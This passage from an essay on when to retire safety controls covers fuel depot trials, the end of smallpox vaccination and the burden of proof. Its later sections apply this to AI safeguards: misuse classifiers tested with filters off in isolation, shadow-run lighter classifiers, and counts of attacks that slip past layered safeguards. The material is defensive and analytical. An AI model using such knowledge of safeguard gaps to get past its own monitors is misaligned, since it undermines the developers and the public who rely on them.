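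A short trial can reveal a large mistake but may miss a small one. If tanks at each of the four depots overfill once a year, as at Site A, there is a 98% chance of at least one overfill in the first year. If they overfill once in ten years, the chance is only 33%. The company should choose the four depots at random, or at least include a busy one, because a trial at the quietest sites reveals little about the others. Staff who know that the valve is off may also take more care at first, so the trial has to last until the new arrangement is routine.

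It must also last longer than any delay before the harm appears. When fewer British parents had their children vaccinated against whooping cough, lingering immunity delayed a large epidemic for several years.

### The end of routine smallpox vaccination

Smallpox vaccination is a well-known control that health authorities retired because the danger had gone. The severe form of the disease killed about 30% of patients, but the vaccine, which contains a live virus, also carried risks. *Modified Vaccinia Virus Ankara as a Viral Vector for Vaccine Candidates* reports about a thousand adverse effects per million first vaccinations in the United States. Breman (2021), in *Smallpox*, gives a death rate of about one in a million, mainly among young children.

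In 1971 an official advisory committee recommended that the United States stop routine smallpox vaccination. Smallpox was still spreading in East Africa and the Indian subcontinent, but the committee judged the chance of anyone bringing it into the country extremely low. If a country vaccinates three million children a year for the first time and about three of them die from the vaccine, the programme has to prevent about ten cases of severe smallpox a year to prevent as many deaths as it causes.

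At that stage, Americans were still relying partly on controls in other countries. The hazard itself disappeared later, with the last natural case of smallpox in 1977. In 1980 the World Health Organization (WHO) certified that the disease had been eradicated and advised every country to stop routine vaccination. *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* explains that the vaccine had become a greater risk than infection.

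The absence of reported smallpox cases was unusually good evidence that the disease was gone, because smallpox infected only humans, had no symptomless carriers and caused a rash that the public recognised. According to Breman, officials also followed up rumours, paid rewards for reported cases, examined schoolchildren for facial scars, confirmed diagnoses in laboratories, and waited at least two years after the last case before certifying a country free of smallpox.

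The withdrawal also happened in stages. The United States stopped routinely vaccinating children in 1972, but *The US Military Commitment to Vaccine Development* records that the army kept vaccinating recruits until the early 1990s, in case an enemy used smallpox as a weapon. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the country resumed vaccination for military personnel and some health workers. Of more than 400,000 recruits, 37 developed heart inflammation or disturbed heart rhythms. After 2003, the military restricted the vaccine to people bound for high-risk areas. *Vaccinia Virus Infections in Martial Arts Gym, Maryland, USA, 2008* notes that health authorities still recommend it for laboratory workers who handle certain related viruses.

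Ending routine smallpox vaccination also removed some protection against monkeypox, a related and less deadly disease now called mpox. A risk register entry covering only smallpox would not have shown this. *A narrative review of pox*, published during an mpox outbreak, links that outbreak to the end of routine vaccination and cites a 1988 warning that such outbreaks would become more common as immunity declined. The owner of a control should list everything it protects against before retiring it. In this case the list would probably not have changed the decision, but it would have given officials a reason to watch for mpox.

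### When a single event would be catastrophic

Withdrawing a control as a trial makes sense only if the first failure would be tolerable. A company can survive a small spill at one of four depots. Nobody should test whether a control is still needed by switching off a reactor's emergency cooling or a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons.

Such a trial would also reveal very little unless it ended in catastrophe. Suppose one expert thinks removing a control would lead to a catastrophe once in a hundred years, and another thinks once in ten thousand years. The chance of a one-year trial passing without a catastrophe is 99% if the first expert is right and 99.99% if the second is right, so that result would shift the odds between them by only about 1%.

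Relaxing a control can't always be reversed. If a user obtains instructions while a classifier is off, the developer can't take them back by switching the classifier on again.

Simulation can replace part of the trial. NIST works through an event tree for malicious code that has to pass several layers of defence to steal data. With all the layers in place, there is about a 15% chance of a $1.4 million loss, or an expected loss of about $205,000. An analyst can delete one layer from the tree and recalculate without putting any data at risk. However, the result depends on how accurate the tree's probabilities are, and the tree omits any route that nobody has thought of.

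Testers can estimate some of those probabilities by switching off a safeguard in an isolated environment, as AISI did with OpenAI's cyber classifiers. The isolation is then itself a control, and after the 2026 incidents, testers have good reason to check it before removing any other control.

A company can also run a lighter control in the background while the existing one still decides what to block. In the invented AI entry, about 200 attempts a year get past the refusals and reach the classifier, which misses two. Suppose a lighter classifier, run on the same requests, would have missed ten. Switching to it would raise residual risk from 0.02 to 0.1 attacks a year, its level a year ago. The company would learn this without letting any extra attempts through. The estimate is optimistic, because attackers would adapt to the lighter classifier once it was live.

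The company can track what happens outside the laboratory by counting precursors, the attempts that got past two of its three safeguards, much as the NRC does at nuclear plants. A rising count is a reason to stop relaxing controls, but a falling count is weaker evidence for relaxing them because reporting may have become less complete. Precursor counts, background runs, isolated tests and simulations have different weaknesses, so a decision to relax a control against catastrophe should rest on several of them.

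### The burden of proof

Evidence about rare events is often too weak to show whether a control is still needed, so the decision can depend on who has the burden of proof.

One side worries about controls that stay in place after they stop being useful. British Safety Council's *Is workplace health safe in 2026* describes the Fingleton review of Britain's nuclear regulation, which criticised the regulator for being too averse to risk and said ALARP had tilted too far towards protection. In an extreme case from the oil industry, UKOPA's slides put the cost of shut-off valves on undersea pipes at £80 million per life saved, beside criteria that reject almost anything above $10 million. If managers have to prove that a danger has gone before dropping a control, and the proof takes 480 years without an incident, they will never drop one. Old controls then use up money and attention that could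 go towards newer dangers.

Wrongly removing a control would be a much larger mistake here than keeping a useless one. If a manager keeps a useless control for ten years, the depot wastes 50 units and can stop paying at any time. If the manager wrongly removes the protection at Site A, the expected loss is 980 units in the first year. If a rule made controls easy to remove, managers would also tend to remove good ones because of the preparedness paradox.

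The other side stresses irreversible losses. A company can recover from a decade of unnecessary spending but cannot undo deaths in a disaster. On this view, anyone who wants to remove a control should have to show that removing it is safe, and any remaining doubt should count in favour of keeping it.

But keeping a control can also do irreversible harm. If countries had kept vaccinating every child against smallpox after 1980, the vaccine would have killed some children to prevent a disease that no longer existed. A classifier that blocks a hospital's security team may stop it from fixing a flaw that an attacker then uses. People can imagine a catastrophe that might follow from relaxing almost any control, so imagining one is not enough reason to keep a control for ever. HSE accepts that few activities are free of risk, and that safety measures have to be balanced against their costs and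 the benefits people give up.

A calculation can show how sure a manager should be before relaxing a control. The third depot's manager believes that tanks there overfill once in a thousand years. If the alternative is that the depot is like Site B, the controls are worth their 5 units a year unless the manager is at least about 95% sure of that belief. If the alternative is that it is like Site A, the manager needs to be about 99.6% sure. HSE applies a similar principle when it demands more rigorous arguments for greater initial risks.

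It is reasonable to expect the owner of a cheap control against a modest, repairable loss to justify it again at each review or drop it. But if a control guards against catastrophe, whoever wants to relax it should have to justify the change. If a spill cost a million units instead of a thousand, the third depot's controls would pay for themselves unless overfills happened less than once in 160,000 years. No record or trial could establish such a low rate, so the manager would have to show that the hazard itself had gone, as health officials did with smallpox. An AI developer has a further reason to accept the duty of justifying any relaxation of a safeguard, because it holds most of the evidence while other people would suffer most of the harm.
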